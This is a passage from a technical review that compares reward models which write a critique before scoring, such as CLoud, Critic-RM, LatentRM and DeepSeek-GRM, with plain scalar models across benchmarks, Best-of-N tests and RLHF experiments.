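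Liu and colleagues, who built the text-verdict model DeepSeek-GRM, found that averaging scores over several critiques barely helped CLoud. They trained their own version from Gemma-2-27B and measured its average accuracy across RewardBench, the two parts of PPE, and RMB, a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness. It scored 68.5 percent with one sampled critique and 68.8 percent with eight. A single critique made of the most probable tokens scored 68.7 percent, only 0.1 points below the eight-critique average. On PPE Correctness, that single critique and the eight-critique average both scored 62.4 percent.

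DeepSeek-GRM adds up the marks it writes instead of averaging them. Its score rose from 67.9 percent with one sample to 70.6 percent with eight and 71.0 percent with 32. Much of this rise only recovers what random sampling loses, because a single judgment made by always choosing the most probable token already scored 69.9 percent.

Liu and colleagues attribute CLoud's flat curve to its scores, which barely changed from one sample to the next even when the critiques changed a lot. In the terms used above, s was small compared with Δ for most pairs. DeepSeek-GRM could also gain by breaking ties, which are rare with a scoring head.

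Their CLoud also differs from the original design. One Gemma network writes the critiques and another, with the scoring head, reads them, so the scorer is never trained to write critiques and may rely on them less than the original CLoud does. The original's small gains nevertheless support the same conclusion.

### Selecting critiques with a second scorer

Averaging gives a careless critique as much weight as a careful one. A second scorer can instead assign each critique a weight w<sub>i</sub>:

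$$\bar r_w = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, r(x,y,\hat c_i)}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose two critiques of response B miss its error and lead to scores of 0.8 and 0.7, while a third finds the error and leads to 0.1. Because most of the critiques are wrong, the plain mean is 0.53, which incorrectly ranks B above response A, whose score is 0.47. A scorer that could identify the third critique as the best could give it all the weight and rank A above B.

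Liu and colleagues trained such a scorer, which they call a meta reward model, for DeepSeek-GRM. It is a 27-billion-parameter network with a scalar output, trained to predict whether a written judgment picked the right response. Its training examples include judgments sampled from DeepSeek-GRM, so that they resemble the judgments it rates in use. During scoring, DeepSeek-GRM writes k judgments, the meta reward model rates them, and the program adds up the scores from the highest-rated half.

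Selecting which judgments to keep raised overall accuracy from 70.6 to 72.0 percent with eight judgments, and from 71.0 to 72.8 percent with 32. Selecting from eight judgments was therefore more accurate than using 32 without selection. Liu and colleagues also varied how many of the 32 judgments they kept.

| Judgments kept | PPE Correctness | RMB | Overall, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.2% | 65.2% | 71.5% |
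| 8 | 64.7% | 69.1% | 72.7% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 70.3% | 72.8% |
| All 32 | 60.4% | 69.7% | 71.0% |

Using only the best-rated judgment worked best on questions with checkable answers, but relying on one judgment lowered performance by more than four points on helpfulness and harmlessness. One sound analysis can be enough to settle whether a calculation is correct, whereas a request for advice has several relevant criteria, and different judgments may cover different ones.

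The meta model has presumably learned which responses tend to be better, so some of its success may come from favoring judgments that match its own ranking of the responses, rather than from recognizing good critiques. A plain scalar model that Liu and colleagues trained from the same Gemma network scored 66.7 percent on PPE Correctness, higher than any figure in that column. On such questions, the meta model may be improving DeepSeek-GRM's results by adding a scalar model's ranking of the responses.

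Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, also replace voting with a learned scorer. Their model first gives five quick answers. If at least four agree, the program accepts that answer. If not, the model writes out several lines of reasoning, a small scorer rates each from 0 to 1, and the program keeps only the highest-rated one. The scorer learns from reference ratings q by people or a stronger model. Its training loss combines the error in each predicted rating q̂ with a penalty for pairs it ranks wrongly or too closely:

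$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{Huber}}(q_i - \hat q_i) + (1-\alpha)\max\big(0,\; m - (\hat q_i - \hat q_j)\big)$$

Here, line of reasoning i has a higher reference rating than j, m is the margin by which their scores should differ, and α sets the balance. The Huber loss grows with the square of small errors but only linearly with large ones, so a few bad reference ratings affect training less.

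On the MATH dataset, a 14-billion-parameter model reached 78.4 percent accuracy with the scorer and 72.8 percent with majority voting, using nearly the same computation. Xue and colleagues inspected the errors and found that voting often chose plausible but incorrect reasoning. Removing the test for early agreement raised computation by 49 percent and lowered accuracy to 75.2 percent, which suggests that long reasoning sometimes makes the model get easy problems wrong. These figures measure how often the model solved problems correctly, so they are only indirect evidence about selecting critiques.

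Both scorers work with models that state a verdict or an answer in text. A model with a scoring head could gain less from selecting among critiques, because a weighted mean of its sampled scores always lies between the lowest and the highest. If the scores hardly differ from one critique to the next, as in Liu and colleagues' version of CLoud, even a perfect selector can correct the ranking of two responses only when their scores are already close.

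### Choosing the best of sixteen responses

In Ankner and colleagues' Best-of-N test on ArenaHard, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote up to 16 answers to each of the 500 prompts, and the answer the reward model selected was compared with one by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The win rate varied so much with which answers were sampled that the researchers averaged it over four sets of answers.

With 16 answers to choose from, the 8B CLoud model's selections had a win rate 1.84 percentage points higher than a plain scalar model's, or about nine more wins in 500. The 70B CLoud model's lead was 0.89 points, or about four more wins in 500. The 70B model's lead was smaller here even though it had been larger on RewardBench's test pairs, where CLoud led by 5.84 points at 70B and 4.65 at 8B. With fewer than 16 answers, CLoud matched or beat the plain model at every number tested.

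Averaging the scores over 16 critiques did not change the win rate at either size, although it required 256 critiques per prompt. In theory, Best-of-N is sensitive to random errors in the scores. If 16 equally good responses get scores that differ only by noise with standard deviation σ, the selection is random and the top score exceeds the true value by about 1.77σ on average. Averaging 16 critiques would cut that excess to 0.44σ. The lack of improvement suggests that most of CLoud's wrong selections come from errors that recur with every critique rather than from randomness in the critiques.

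Yu and colleagues ran a best-of-16 test on MT-Bench, with answers by the 8B and 70B versions of Llama-3.1-Instruct. Both variants of Critic-RM selected better answers than the plain scalar model and the retrained CLoud did. The results appear only in a bar chart, with an axis that runs from about 8 to 8.75 on MT-Bench's ten-point scale. The differences are therefore fractions of a point, and they could be noise, since the chart has no error bars.

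### Reinforcement learning with the scores

Lee and colleagues tested LatentRM as the source of rewards in RLHF. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which they had also used to build their reward models, for 100 steps of GRPO. Each step used 128 prompts with four responses each, so the reward model scored about 51,000 responses. They repeated the training with three other reward models. Each resulting language model then answered 200 held-out prompts from each of the five data sources, and a larger model, Qwen3.7-Plus, chose between the answers. They used a regression to correct the win rates for the judge's preference for long answers.

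The last column of this table shows how often the language model trained with LatentRM beat the one trained with the reward model in that row.

| Reward model | Kendall's tau, held-out prompts | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | Win rate of LatentRM's language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% | 58.5% |
| Text-verdict | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% | 51.5% |
| MultitaskRM | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% | 52.0% |
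| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% | – |

LatentRM's language model also beat the untrained starting model 56.9 percent of the time. It wrote the shortest answers of the four trained models, 1,289 tokens on average, so it did not win by writing more. It did worse than MultitaskRM's language model on safety and adversarial prompts.

With 1,000 comparisons, a win rate has a standard error of roughly 1.6 points. LatentRM's language model leads the plain scalar model's by much more than that. Its leads over MultitaskRM's and the text-verdict model's are not much larger than the standard error, and a second training run could reverse them. The experiment therefore supports writing a critique before scoring, but it doesn't show that LatentRM's way of training the critique writer is better than MultitaskRM's.

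Lee and colleagues conclude that the plain scalar model suffered from overoptimization, in which a language model learns to exploit errors in the reward. Their evidence is that the language model trained on its scores won 41.5 percent of the time against the one trained on LatentRM's, while the untrained model won 43.1 percent. That gap is about one standard error, so it is weak evidence of harm, though it also shows no visible benefit from training on the plain scalar scores.

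More surprisingly, the text-verdict model's language model nearly matched LatentRM's, even though the text-verdict model ranked held-out responses worst and had the lowest PPE Correctness score. Of the three tests, only RM-Bench placed it well ahead of the plain scalar model. RM-Bench's hard comparisons reveal when a reward model favors elaborate style, a bias that a language model could easily learn to exploit in training. With only four reward models, however, the agreement between RM-Bench and the language models' results could be a coincidence.

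### Why gains on test pairs can shrink in use

A more accurate reward model changes the outcome of Best-of-N only when it picks a different response, and two reward models often pick the same one. If CLoud and the plain scalar model agreed on 60 percent of prompts, an overall gain of 1.84 points would mean a gain of 4.6 points on the other 40 percent. A different response changes the win rate only if it also changes the judge's verdict, and a response can be clearly better than the plain model's choice but still lose to the 70B opponent.

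Test pairs can also differ from the answers a reward model compares in use. Many RewardBench pairs contain a strong answer and a weak one, whereas sixteen answers from one language model may all be decent, or all contain the same mistake. The order of the best few then matters most, and a reward model can improve its pairwise accuracy without ranking those any better.

Reinforcement learning narrows the differences further. Lee and colleagues' language models all started out identical, trained for only 100 steps, and were penalized for moving away from the starting point, so their answers had limited room to diverge. GRPO also rescales rewards within each group, so a reward model that gets the order right by a small margin can have nearly the same effect as one that gets it right by a large margin. This removes part of the advantage that a finely graded scoring head has over written marks.

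## Whether the critique makes scores more accurate

A fair test of the critique compares two reward models trained from the same starting network on the same preference pairs, only one of which writes a critique before scoring. Several groups have run comparisons close to this. Their results range from a gain of ten percentage points to a loss of four. The table shows the main ones for text.

| Critique-conditioned model | Starting model | Preference labels | Test | Gain over a plain scalar model, in points |
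|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLoud | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | RewardBench | 4.65 |
| CLoud | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | RewardBench | 5.84 |
| CLoud, retrained by Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Mostly people | RewardBench | 1.2 |
| Critic-RM, two versions | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Mostly people | RewardBench | 3.2 and 4.1 |
| MultitaskRM and LatentRM | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Five public datasets | RM-Bench | 6.0 and 7.1 |
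| MultitaskRM and LatentRM | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Five public datasets | PPE Correctness | 6.1 and 6.3 |

### Why CLoud's gain shrank

Ankner and colleagues trained every model with two random seeds and tuned the plain and critique-writing versions separately. The critique-writing version, CLoud, did better than the plain one in all four RewardBench categories at both 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. In Chat and Safety, the 8-billion-parameter CLoud model also beat the 70-billion-parameter plain model.

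The training prompts may explain that surprising result. They mainly cover chat, instruction following and reasoning, so the preference labels probably contain little information about when to refuse a request. The teacher critiques came from a finished chat model, and a reward model that learns to copy them could pick up some of the chat model's judgment about refusals.

Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a stronger starting model and mostly human labels. On RewardBench, their plain scalar model scored 86.4 percent, the retrained CLoud 87.6, and the two versions of Critic-RM 89.6 and 90.5. Critic-RM's gain over the scalar model was therefore 3.2 to 4.1 percentage points, which Yu and colleagues report as a relative gain of 3.7 to 4.7 percent.

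CLoud's lead fell from 5.84 points in the original experiment to 1.2 in the re-run, partly because a better plain model leaves fewer errors to correct. In the original experiment, the 70B CLoud model averaged about 82.8 percent, so its plain counterpart averaged about 77 percent. CLoud therefore removed about 25 percent of the plain model's errors in that experiment, but only 9 percent in the re-run. Critic-RM removed 24 to 30 percent of the errors made by the re-run's plain model, so a large improvement is possible even over a strong baseline.

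Chance may also explain some of the differences. Given the sizes of RewardBench's categories, the choice of test pairs alone gives the difference between two averages a standard error of up to 0.9 points. A lead of 1.2 points is therefore hard to distinguish from zero, but leads of 3.2 or 4.1 points are much larger than that error.

The teacher's critiques may have helped less in the re-run because the plain model already scored higher than the teacher. The teacher, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, scores 84.1 percent on RewardBench as a text-verdict judge. The original plain model scored about seven points lower, and CLoud closed most of that gap. In the re-run, the plain model scored two points higher than the teacher.

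The starting model matters for a similar reason. Training on critiques was also the first instruction tuning that Ankner and colleagues' base models received, while Yu and colleagues' model had already received some. Ye and colleagues likewise found that critiques lowered the accuracy of one starting model that was already well tuned.

It is less clear which categories improved. In Yu and colleagues' table, the plain model scores 88.0 percent on Reasoning and 83.8 on Safety, which would put most of the improvement in Safety, with gains of 5.2 points for CLoud and more than ten for Critic-RM. But *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a later paper on a text-verdict model, lists five of the other models in that table with their Reasoning and Safety scores swapped. If the plain model's scores are swapped too, CLoud gained 3.8 points on Reasoning and only 1.0 on Safety. In either case,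 the critiques did not improve accuracy on Chat, where the plain model was right on 98.3 percent of pairs. On Chat Hard they added 1.1 points for CLoud and 2.5 and 5.1 for the two versions of Critic-RM.

### What Critic-RM gains without a teacher

Critic-RM trains on critiques written by its own starting model, so knowledge from a stronger model can't explain its lead. The starting model already judges well, scoring 84.0 percent on RewardBench before any preference training, and the critiques give the scoring head access to that ability. This may be why Critic-RM needs few labels. Yu and colleagues report that a tenth of the labeled data was enough for it to outscore the standard reward model.

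Two other differences could contribute. Critic-RM gets instructions suited to each kind of request, while a plain scalar model gets none. Critic-RM also trains only on filtered pairs, so the plain model may have learned from more wrong labels.

Yu and colleagues also tested the models on data unlike their training data. CrossEval covers single skills, such as coding and using software tools, and pairs of skills. QA Feedback contains preferences between answers to questions, and SHP is built from votes on Reddit. The last column shows the starting model used as a judge that gives its verdict in text, without further training. All figures are accuracies in percent.

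| Test | Plain scalar | CLoud | Critic-RM, summarizing | Critic-RM, ranking | Starting model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrossEval, average | 70.1 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 71.8 |
| CrossEval, coding with reasoning | 68.3 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 79.3 | 78.2 |
| CrossEval, tools with reasoning | 72.0 | 71.1 | 71.6 | 72.0 | 69.5 |
| QA Feedback | 58.3 | 59.2 | 60.4 | 60.2 | 59.2 |
| SHP | 65.1 | 64.8 | 67.9 | 66.2 | 63.3 |

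Critic-RM's advantage on unfamiliar data is about as large as on RewardBench, although it varies considerably by skill. On coding with reasoning, the plain scalar model did ten points worse than the network it started from, and the ranking version of Critic-RM recovered all of the loss. Training a network only to output scores seems to waste some of its ability to judge. The comparison is not exact, because the starting network reads both responses together while the trained models read one at a time.

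### What the reasoning adds and what the scoring head adds

Lee and colleagues trained their models from the same 4-billion-parameter network, varying whether the model reasons in writing and whether a scoring head produces the scores. They also tested the network without further training, prompting it to reason in writing and score the responses.

| Model | Reasons first | Source of the score | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness | Kendall's tau, held-out prompts |
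|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain scalar | No | Head | 75.7% | 65.8% | 0.673 |
| Untrained network | Yes | Written marks | 77.8% | 67.2% | 0.497 |
| Text-verdict | Yes | Written marks | 81.3% | 64.0% | 0.588 |
| MultitaskRM | Yes | Head | 81.7% | 71.9% | 0.706 |
| LatentRM | Yes | Head | 82.8% | 72.1% | 0.712 |

Comparing the text-verdict model with MultitaskRM best isolates the effect of the head, because the writer is trained with the same reward in both. Adding a head that reads the reasoning raised tau on held-out prompts from 0.588 to 0.706, which means the share of pairs ranked correctly rose from about 79 to 85 percent. It added 7.9 points on PPE Correctness but only 0.4 on RM-Bench. The head comes with a second network that rereads the whole text, so some of this gain may come from the extra parameters.

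MultitaskRM and the plain scalar model both use a scoring head, so comparing them shows what the reasoning adds. MultitaskRM scores 6.0 points higher on RM-Bench and 6.1 points higher on PPE Correctness. On the held-out prompts, its tau is only 0.033 higher, so the share of pairs it orders correctly rises by less than two percentage points. On this familiar data, then, the scoring head matters more than the reasoning. On RM-Bench, nearly all of the improvement comes with the reasoning, and on PPE Correctness, the trained models improve only when they have both the reasoning and the head.

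The untrained network had been given no preference pairs from the training set, yet it beat the plain scalar model on both unfamiliar tests. It did far worse on held-out prompts like those in the training data. Scalar training taught the network which kinds of responses were preferred in those datasets, and much of that knowledge did not carry over to the unfamiliar tests.

The averages also hide large differences between subjects. The table gives accuracy in percent.

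| Test and subject | Plain scalar | Text-verdict | LatentRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 71.9 | 75.0 | 78.5 |
| RM-Bench, mathematics | 71.1 | 90.9 | 90.9 |
| RM-Bench, code | 65.0 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| RM-Bench, safety | 94.8 | 93.1 | 95.1 |
| PPE, general knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 71.0 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| PPE, mathematics (MATH) | 76.1 | 85.6 | 92.7 |
| PPE, science (GPQA) | 58.4 | 59.1 | 70.0 |
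| PPE, programming (MBPP-Plus) | 59.5 | 50.0 | 61.6 |
| PPE, exact instructions (IFEval) | 64.1 | 52.3 | 55.4 |

About 70 percent of LatentRM's gain on RM-Bench comes from mathematics. The code score rose by less than two points, though code would also seem to benefit from careful checking. On held-out UltraFeedback conversations, tau rose only from 0.649 to 0.662, or six or seven more correctly ranked pairs per thousand. Accuracy on the held-out science and code pairs rose more, from 80 to about 86 percent.

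### An advantage from reading the whole list

A serious weakness of LatentRM's comparison is that its writer and scorer read all the candidate responses together, while the plain scalar model reads one at a time. For PPE Correctness, Lee and colleagues merged each prompt's five pairs into a single list of up to ten responses, about half of them correct.

A list like this can reveal the correct answer. If five responses to a mathematics problem end in 42 and the other five end in 12, 36, 40, 45 and 84, a model that reads them together can guess that 42 is correct because it recurs, and so rank all five pairs correctly without solving the problem. A model that reads one response at a time can't see which answer recurs.

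The results by subject fit this explanation. LatentRM beats the plain scalar model by 16.6 points on mathematics, 11.6 on science and 9.6 on general knowledge, where correct responses share a final answer. It leads by 2.1 points on programming and trails by 8.7 on following exact instructions, where correct responses can differ in every line. However, written reasoning may also be better suited to mathematics than to programming, so these results don't confirm the explanation.

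Reading responses as a list could also help on RM-Bench. If Lee and colleagues merged its pairs in the same way, each list holds three versions of the correct response and three of the wrong one, written in different styles. A model that reads all six together can easily detect that style and correctness vary separately. LatentRM scored 83.5 percent on the easy comparisons and 81.3 percent on the hard ones, while the plain scalar model fell from 86.7 to 61.6 percent. Some of LatentRM's smaller drop may come from the list format rather than from the critique.

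An experiment could separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of seeing the whole list by giving a plain scoring head the whole list without reasoning, or by having LatentRM score each response alone. Lee and colleagues' main comparison includes neither test. Their scorer also trains on eight different critiques of every list, which is a little like having eight variants of each training example and might reduce overfitting by itself.

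Wu and colleagues provide cleaner evidence that written reasoning improves accuracy, although their model has no separate scoring head. The model sees both responses side by side whether it answers with its first token or reasons first, so seeing them together doesn't favor either mode. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Test | 4B, first token | 4B, reasoning first | 8B, first token | 8B, reasoning first |
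|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 85.9 | 90.5 | 87.5 | 91.9 |
| RM-Bench | 77.7 | 84.6 | 80.3 | 88.2 |
| JudgeBench | 67.0 | 69.4 | 65.1 | 72.4 |

Reasoning before scoring improved all six results, by 2.4 to 7.9 points. The reasoning mode had an additional round of reinforcement learning, so the comparison still can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of more training. Even so, the comparison makes it unlikely that list reading explains all of LatentRM's gain on RM-Bench.

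### Where the plain scalar model does better

On held-out safety pairs from WildGuard, the plain scalar model beat both MultitaskRM and LatentRM. Its tau of 0.929 corresponds to about 17 errors on 480 pairs, while the other two made 30 and 36. The plain model also assigned higher probabilities to the recorded preferences. On RM-Bench's unfamiliar safety prompts, the three models scored within two points of each other, so the plain model may have learned labeling habits specific to WildGuard.

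The drop in accuracy on exact instructions is harder to dismiss. These prompts set requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. The plain scalar model was right on 64.1 percent of pairs, while no model that reasoned in writing got above 56.3 percent. The network scored 53.2 percent before training, so the weakness was already there. Language models are bad at counting words when they describe a text, and an evaluation that covers up to ten responses leaves little space to check each one. A plain scalar model might do better by picking up rough cues, such as length or layout, that correlate with following the instruction.

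The plain scalar model also scores higher on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, 86.7 percent to LatentRM's 83.5. In these comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, so a model can choose it just by favoring elaborate writing. For most uses, LatentRM's 20-point gain on the hard comparisons outweighs the loss of a few points on the easy ones.

### Results from other re-runs

In Liu and colleagues' DeepSeek-GRM experiments, the retrained CLoud scored 62.4 percent on PPE Correctness with one critique, while a plain scalar model built on the same Gemma model scored 66.7 percent. Across four benchmarks, CLoud averaged 68.7 and the scalar model 68.6, because CLoud did better on RMB's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs.

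Liu and colleagues' CLoud reads one response at a time, and its critiques did not help on the test where LatentRM gained six points. This strengthens the suspicion that LatentRM benefits from comparing answers within a list. But better critiques could also explain the gain, because LatentRM trains its critique writer by reinforcement learning, while CLoud's writer only imitates stored critiques.

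In Feng and colleagues' BTPO experiments, fixed critiques changed a plain scalar model's accuracy by less than one point on every task. With at most 1,000 test pairs per task, none of these differences is distinguishable from chance. A small model's unfiltered critiques evidently add little useful information when the scorer already has the response as input.

The largest gain, ten percentage points, comes from Zhang and colleagues' model for images and video. That is only 17 more correct judgments on 170 test pairs, and unlike the version that gives only a score, the model was trained on human annotators' explanations.

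In the re-runs, adding a critique clearly improves a reward model when the critiques came from a much stronger teacher or from people, when developers filtered them, or when reinforcement learning shaped them. The gains mostly disappear when the critiques came from a weak model or the scorer had no part in learning to write them. LatentRM is an exception to the last point, since it gains from critiques even though its scorer is a separate network.

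### The missing control

A critique-conditioned model differs from a plain one in two ways. It has trained on critiques, and it reads a critique when it scores. The missing control is a model that trains on the same critiques but scores without one. If A is accuracy, the total gain divides into two parts:

$$A_{\text{critique}} - A_{\text{plain}} = \underbrace{(A_{\text{critique}} - A_{\text{control}})}_{\text{reading a critique}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{plain}})}_{\text{training on critiques}}$$

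Suppose the plain model reaches 86 percent accuracy, the control 88 and the full model 89. Two of the three points gained would then come from training. A developer could skip the critique when scoring, which would save hundreds of runs of the network per response and lower accuracy by only one point.

Removing the critique from a finished CLoud model would be an unfair test, because its head was never trained to score at the end of a response. A better design would add a second scoring head at that point and train both heads with the Bradley-Terry loss while the network also learns to write critiques. The second head can't use the critique, which comes after the response, so any advantage it has over a plain scalar model would have to come from how the network was trained.

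The main comparisons in the CLoud, Critic-RM and LatentRM papers leave out this control, a scorer trained on critiques that it doesn't write when scoring. *Joint Reward Modeling* trains an image scorer in much this way. Separating the effect of training on critiques from the effect of reading them requires comparing such a scorer with a plain reward model and a critique-reading model, all with the same starting network and data. Ankner and colleagues also mention a 2024 method by Yang and colleagues, which keeps a reward model's language head and trains it on the responses themselves to prevent overfitting. A model trained this way could serve as another control, because part of the benefit could come from training on any relevant text, even if it contains no criticism.

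Wu and colleagues ran the closest experiment for text. They trained their model to give its verdict in the first token, used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason, and then tested the first-token verdict again.

| Test | 4B, before | 4B, after | 8B, before | 8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 86.0% | 85.9% | 87.8% | 87.5% |
| RM-Bench | 77.8% | 77.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% |
| JudgeBench | 66.9% | 67.0% | 64.4% | 65.1% |

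Learning to reason left the model's quick verdicts almost unchanged. The model did better only when it wrote out its reasoning, which suggests that the benefit came from extra computation rather than better internal representations. But the test made it hard for training to improve the quick verdicts, because the model received no critiques from a teacher and Wu and colleagues did not train the quick verdict further after the network had learned to reason. CLoud, by contrast, trains its reward head on a network that has already learned to write critiques.

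Training on preferences helped the reasoning more than the reverse. When Wu and colleagues skipped preference training, the first stage, the accuracy of the 8B model's reasoned verdicts fell by 4.3 points on RewardBench and 4.8 on RM-Bench. The 4B model's accuracy changed by less than one point on these two tests, but fell from 69.4 to 55.1 percent on JudgeBench because the model often failed to reach a verdict.

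Jiao and colleagues' results complicate the case for extra computation. Their text-verdict model, BR-RM, first selects a few criteria and notes possible faults, then uses these to re-examine the responses. When the team stopped enforcing this format in training, the model found shortcuts and sometimes wrote very little before its verdict. Its average accuracy over three benchmarks fell only from 82.6 to 82.1 percent with 8 billion parameters, and from 84.2 to 83.3 percent with 14 billion. When the team tried one to four rounds of reasoning with the 14B model, accuracy was highest with two rounds and declined after that.

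### Plain scalar models trained on more data

The like-for-like tests show what a critique adds to a given plain model, but a developer could also improve the plain model in other ways. INF-ORM, a plain scalar model built on Llama-3.1-70B, scores 95.1 percent on RewardBench, while the better version of Critic-RM, built on a model from the same family, scores 90.5. Different training data therefore gave a plain model a larger lead on this test than critiques gave Critic-RM.

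INF-ORM does less well on harder tests. Jiao and colleagues list its score on RM-Bench as 70.9 percent, and only 44.8 percent on the hard comparisons. They conclude from such results that scalar models reach a plateau on reasoning tasks. However, their table omits Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 family of plain scalar models trained on tens of millions of preference pairs. Wu and colleagues report RM-Bench scores of 81.6 percent for its Qwen3-based version with 4 billion parameters and 82.6 percent for the one with 8 billion. The plateau was due at least as much to the older models' training data as to their design.

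The *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper gives further results, including the figures for PPE Correctness and for the Llama-based model in this table.

| Model | Kind | RewardBench | RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3-4B | Plain scalar | 93.4% | 81.6% | 74.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama-3.1-8B | Plain scalar | 96.4% | 92.8% | 83.4% |
| BR-RM, Qwen3-8B | Text-verdict | 91.0% | 85.0% | – |
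| Wu and colleagues' network, 8B, reasoning first | Text-verdict | 91.9% | 88.2% | – |
| Critic-RM, ranking, Llama-3.1-70B | Critique-conditioned | 90.5% | – | – |
| LatentRM, Qwen3-4B | Critique-conditioned | – | 82.8% | 72.1% |

At 4 billion parameters, the plain Skywork model scores 1.2 points below LatentRM on RM-Bench and 2.6 points above it on PPE Correctness. LatentRM trained on about 43,000 prompts, a tiny fraction of Skywork's data, so its reasoning made up for a lot of missing preference data. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 scores well above these two models on both tests. It also beats the Qwen3 version of the same size by ten points on RM-Bench, so the starting network can matter a lot even when the preference data are similar.

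These comparisons across papers are rough. Wu and colleagues report that INF-ORM scores 73.8 percent on RM-Bench, while Jiao and colleagues report 70.9 percent, so a difference of two or three points between papers may come only from the testing procedure. LatentRM's list format is another reason for caution.

RewardBench 2 would be a better common test, but it can't yet settle the question. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper reports 84.1 percent for the 8B Llama model and 75.5 percent for the 4B Qwen3 model. CLoud and Critic-RM came out before the benchmark existed, and Lee and colleagues' comparisons use RM-Bench and PPE Correctness. None of these critique-conditioned models was trained on nearly as much data as Skywork's. A critique might still add several points to a plain model that strong, or it might mostly repeat what the model had already learned from its data.

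Testing whether a critique makes scores more accurate takes considerable time, because reasoning models are slow. On two H100 processors, Jiao and colleagues measured 0.015 seconds per judgment for a plain scalar model with 7 billion parameters, 0.25 seconds for INF-ORM with 70 billion, and 9.5 seconds for BR-RM with 8 billion. They also timed a 7-billion-parameter text-verdict model that reasons only once, which is closer to the work of writing a single critique. It took 5.1 seconds, about 340 times as long as the plain model of the same size.

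## Whether better critiques give better scores

If critiques raise accuracy because of what they contain, better critiques should raise it more. This is hard to test because a model that writes better critiques is usually also a better judge, so its critiques and scores can improve together even if the scoring head hardly uses the critiques.

### Measures of critique quality

The simplest measure of a critique checks only its verdict. The tester counts how often critiques of right and wrong answers reach the correct verdict, and often reports the result as an F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic rejects 50 answers, 30 of them rightly. Its precision is 30/50 = 0.60, its recall is 30/40 = 0.75, and its F1 score is 0.67. A critic can score well through luck or surface cues, because this measure doesn't check its reasons.

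Repair tests check a critique's content indirectly. Another model reads the critique and revises the answer, and the tester counts how many revised answers are correct. A note that one coefficient has the wrong sign identifies an error the model can fix, unlike a complaint that the solution "lacks clarity". However, a critique that includes the right answer also passes, even if it never identifies the mistake.

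For requests with no single correct answer, researchers compare the critique with a reference, usually a person's written reasons for a preference. They split the reference into separate points and count how many appear in the critique. This method gives no credit for a valid reason that the person didn't think of.

A critique can do well on any of these measures and still be useless to a scoring head, which needs critiques that differ between a good response and a bad one. If two responses are both clear, critiques that accurately praise their clarity don't help to rank them.

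### Six critics and three starting models

Ye and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of critics. They took 5,000 pairs of chatbot responses with human preference labels and had six language models each critique every response in one short paragraph. They then trained a separate scalar reward model on each critic's critiques and tested it on pairs critiqued by the same critic, so each reward model could learn how much weight to give that critic's critiques.

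They repeated the experiment with three starting models. Two were base models, Llama-2-7B and a 35-billion-parameter model from Cohere. The third was Command R, which Cohere made by training its 35B base model further, including on a large amount of preference data.

The table gives RewardBench accuracy in percent, with equal weight on the four categories. The "critique quality" column is an F1 score for how well a critic's points match those in reference critiques by GPT-4, so GPT-4-Turbo has no entry.

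| Critic | Critique quality | Llama-2-7B | 35B base | Command R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.7 | 56.5 | 69.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.55 | 47.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.62 | 52.9 | 59.2 | 64.8 |
| Command R | 0.63 | 51.6 | 59.2 | 65.8 |
| Command R+ | 0.64 | 54.7 | 61.4 | 61.1 |
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 0.64 | 53.9 | 57.6 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | – | 58.0 | 68.0 | 70.4 |

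Stronger critics usually helped the two base models more. GPT-4-Turbo's critiques raised accuracy by 8.3 and 11.5 points, and those of Command R+, which has about 100 billion parameters, raised it by about 5 points on each. The weakest critic lowered the smaller base model's accuracy. Ye and colleagues report larger gains for GPT-4-Turbo, 16 and 14 points, but their category scores don't support these figures. On the 35B base model, no category rose by more than 13.5 points, so no average of the four could rise by 14.

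The averages also include some odd results. Without critiques, the Llama-2-7B reward model was right on only 20 percent of Chat pairs, well below chance. With more training data, the 35B model's Chat accuracy rose to about 91 percent, so the low scores probably reflect how little data the models had. The Reasoning results are clearer. The Llama-2-7B reward model scored 54.5 percent without critiques, 43.1 with critiques from Llama-2-7B-Chat, 69.9 with critiques from Command R+ and 75.0 with critiques from GPT-4-Turbo. The responses and labels were the same each time, so the critiques clearly affected the scores.

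Critiques from five of the six critics lowered Command R's average accuracy, and those from GPT-4-Turbo raised it by less than one point. Reasoning accuracy fell from 90.3 to 72.8 percent with critiques from Command R+, although its critiques were the best or second-best among the five critics that Ye and colleagues graded. On PandaLM, which has 762 prompts, each labeled by three people, accuracy fell from 63 percent to between 51 and 55 percent with every critic. The exception was Chat Hard, where Command R+ critiques raised accuracy from 73.9 to 77.0 percent and GPT-4-Turbo critiques raised it to 82.5 percent.

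Ye and colleagues suspect that Command R had little to gain because it could already judge preferences well. That would explain a small benefit, but not a 17-point loss. Poor critiques can't fully explain the loss either, because the 35B base model reached 81.4 percent on Reasoning with the same Command R+ critiques. Training lasted only 155 steps, which may have been enough to disrupt Command R's existing judgment but not enough to teach it to use the critiques.

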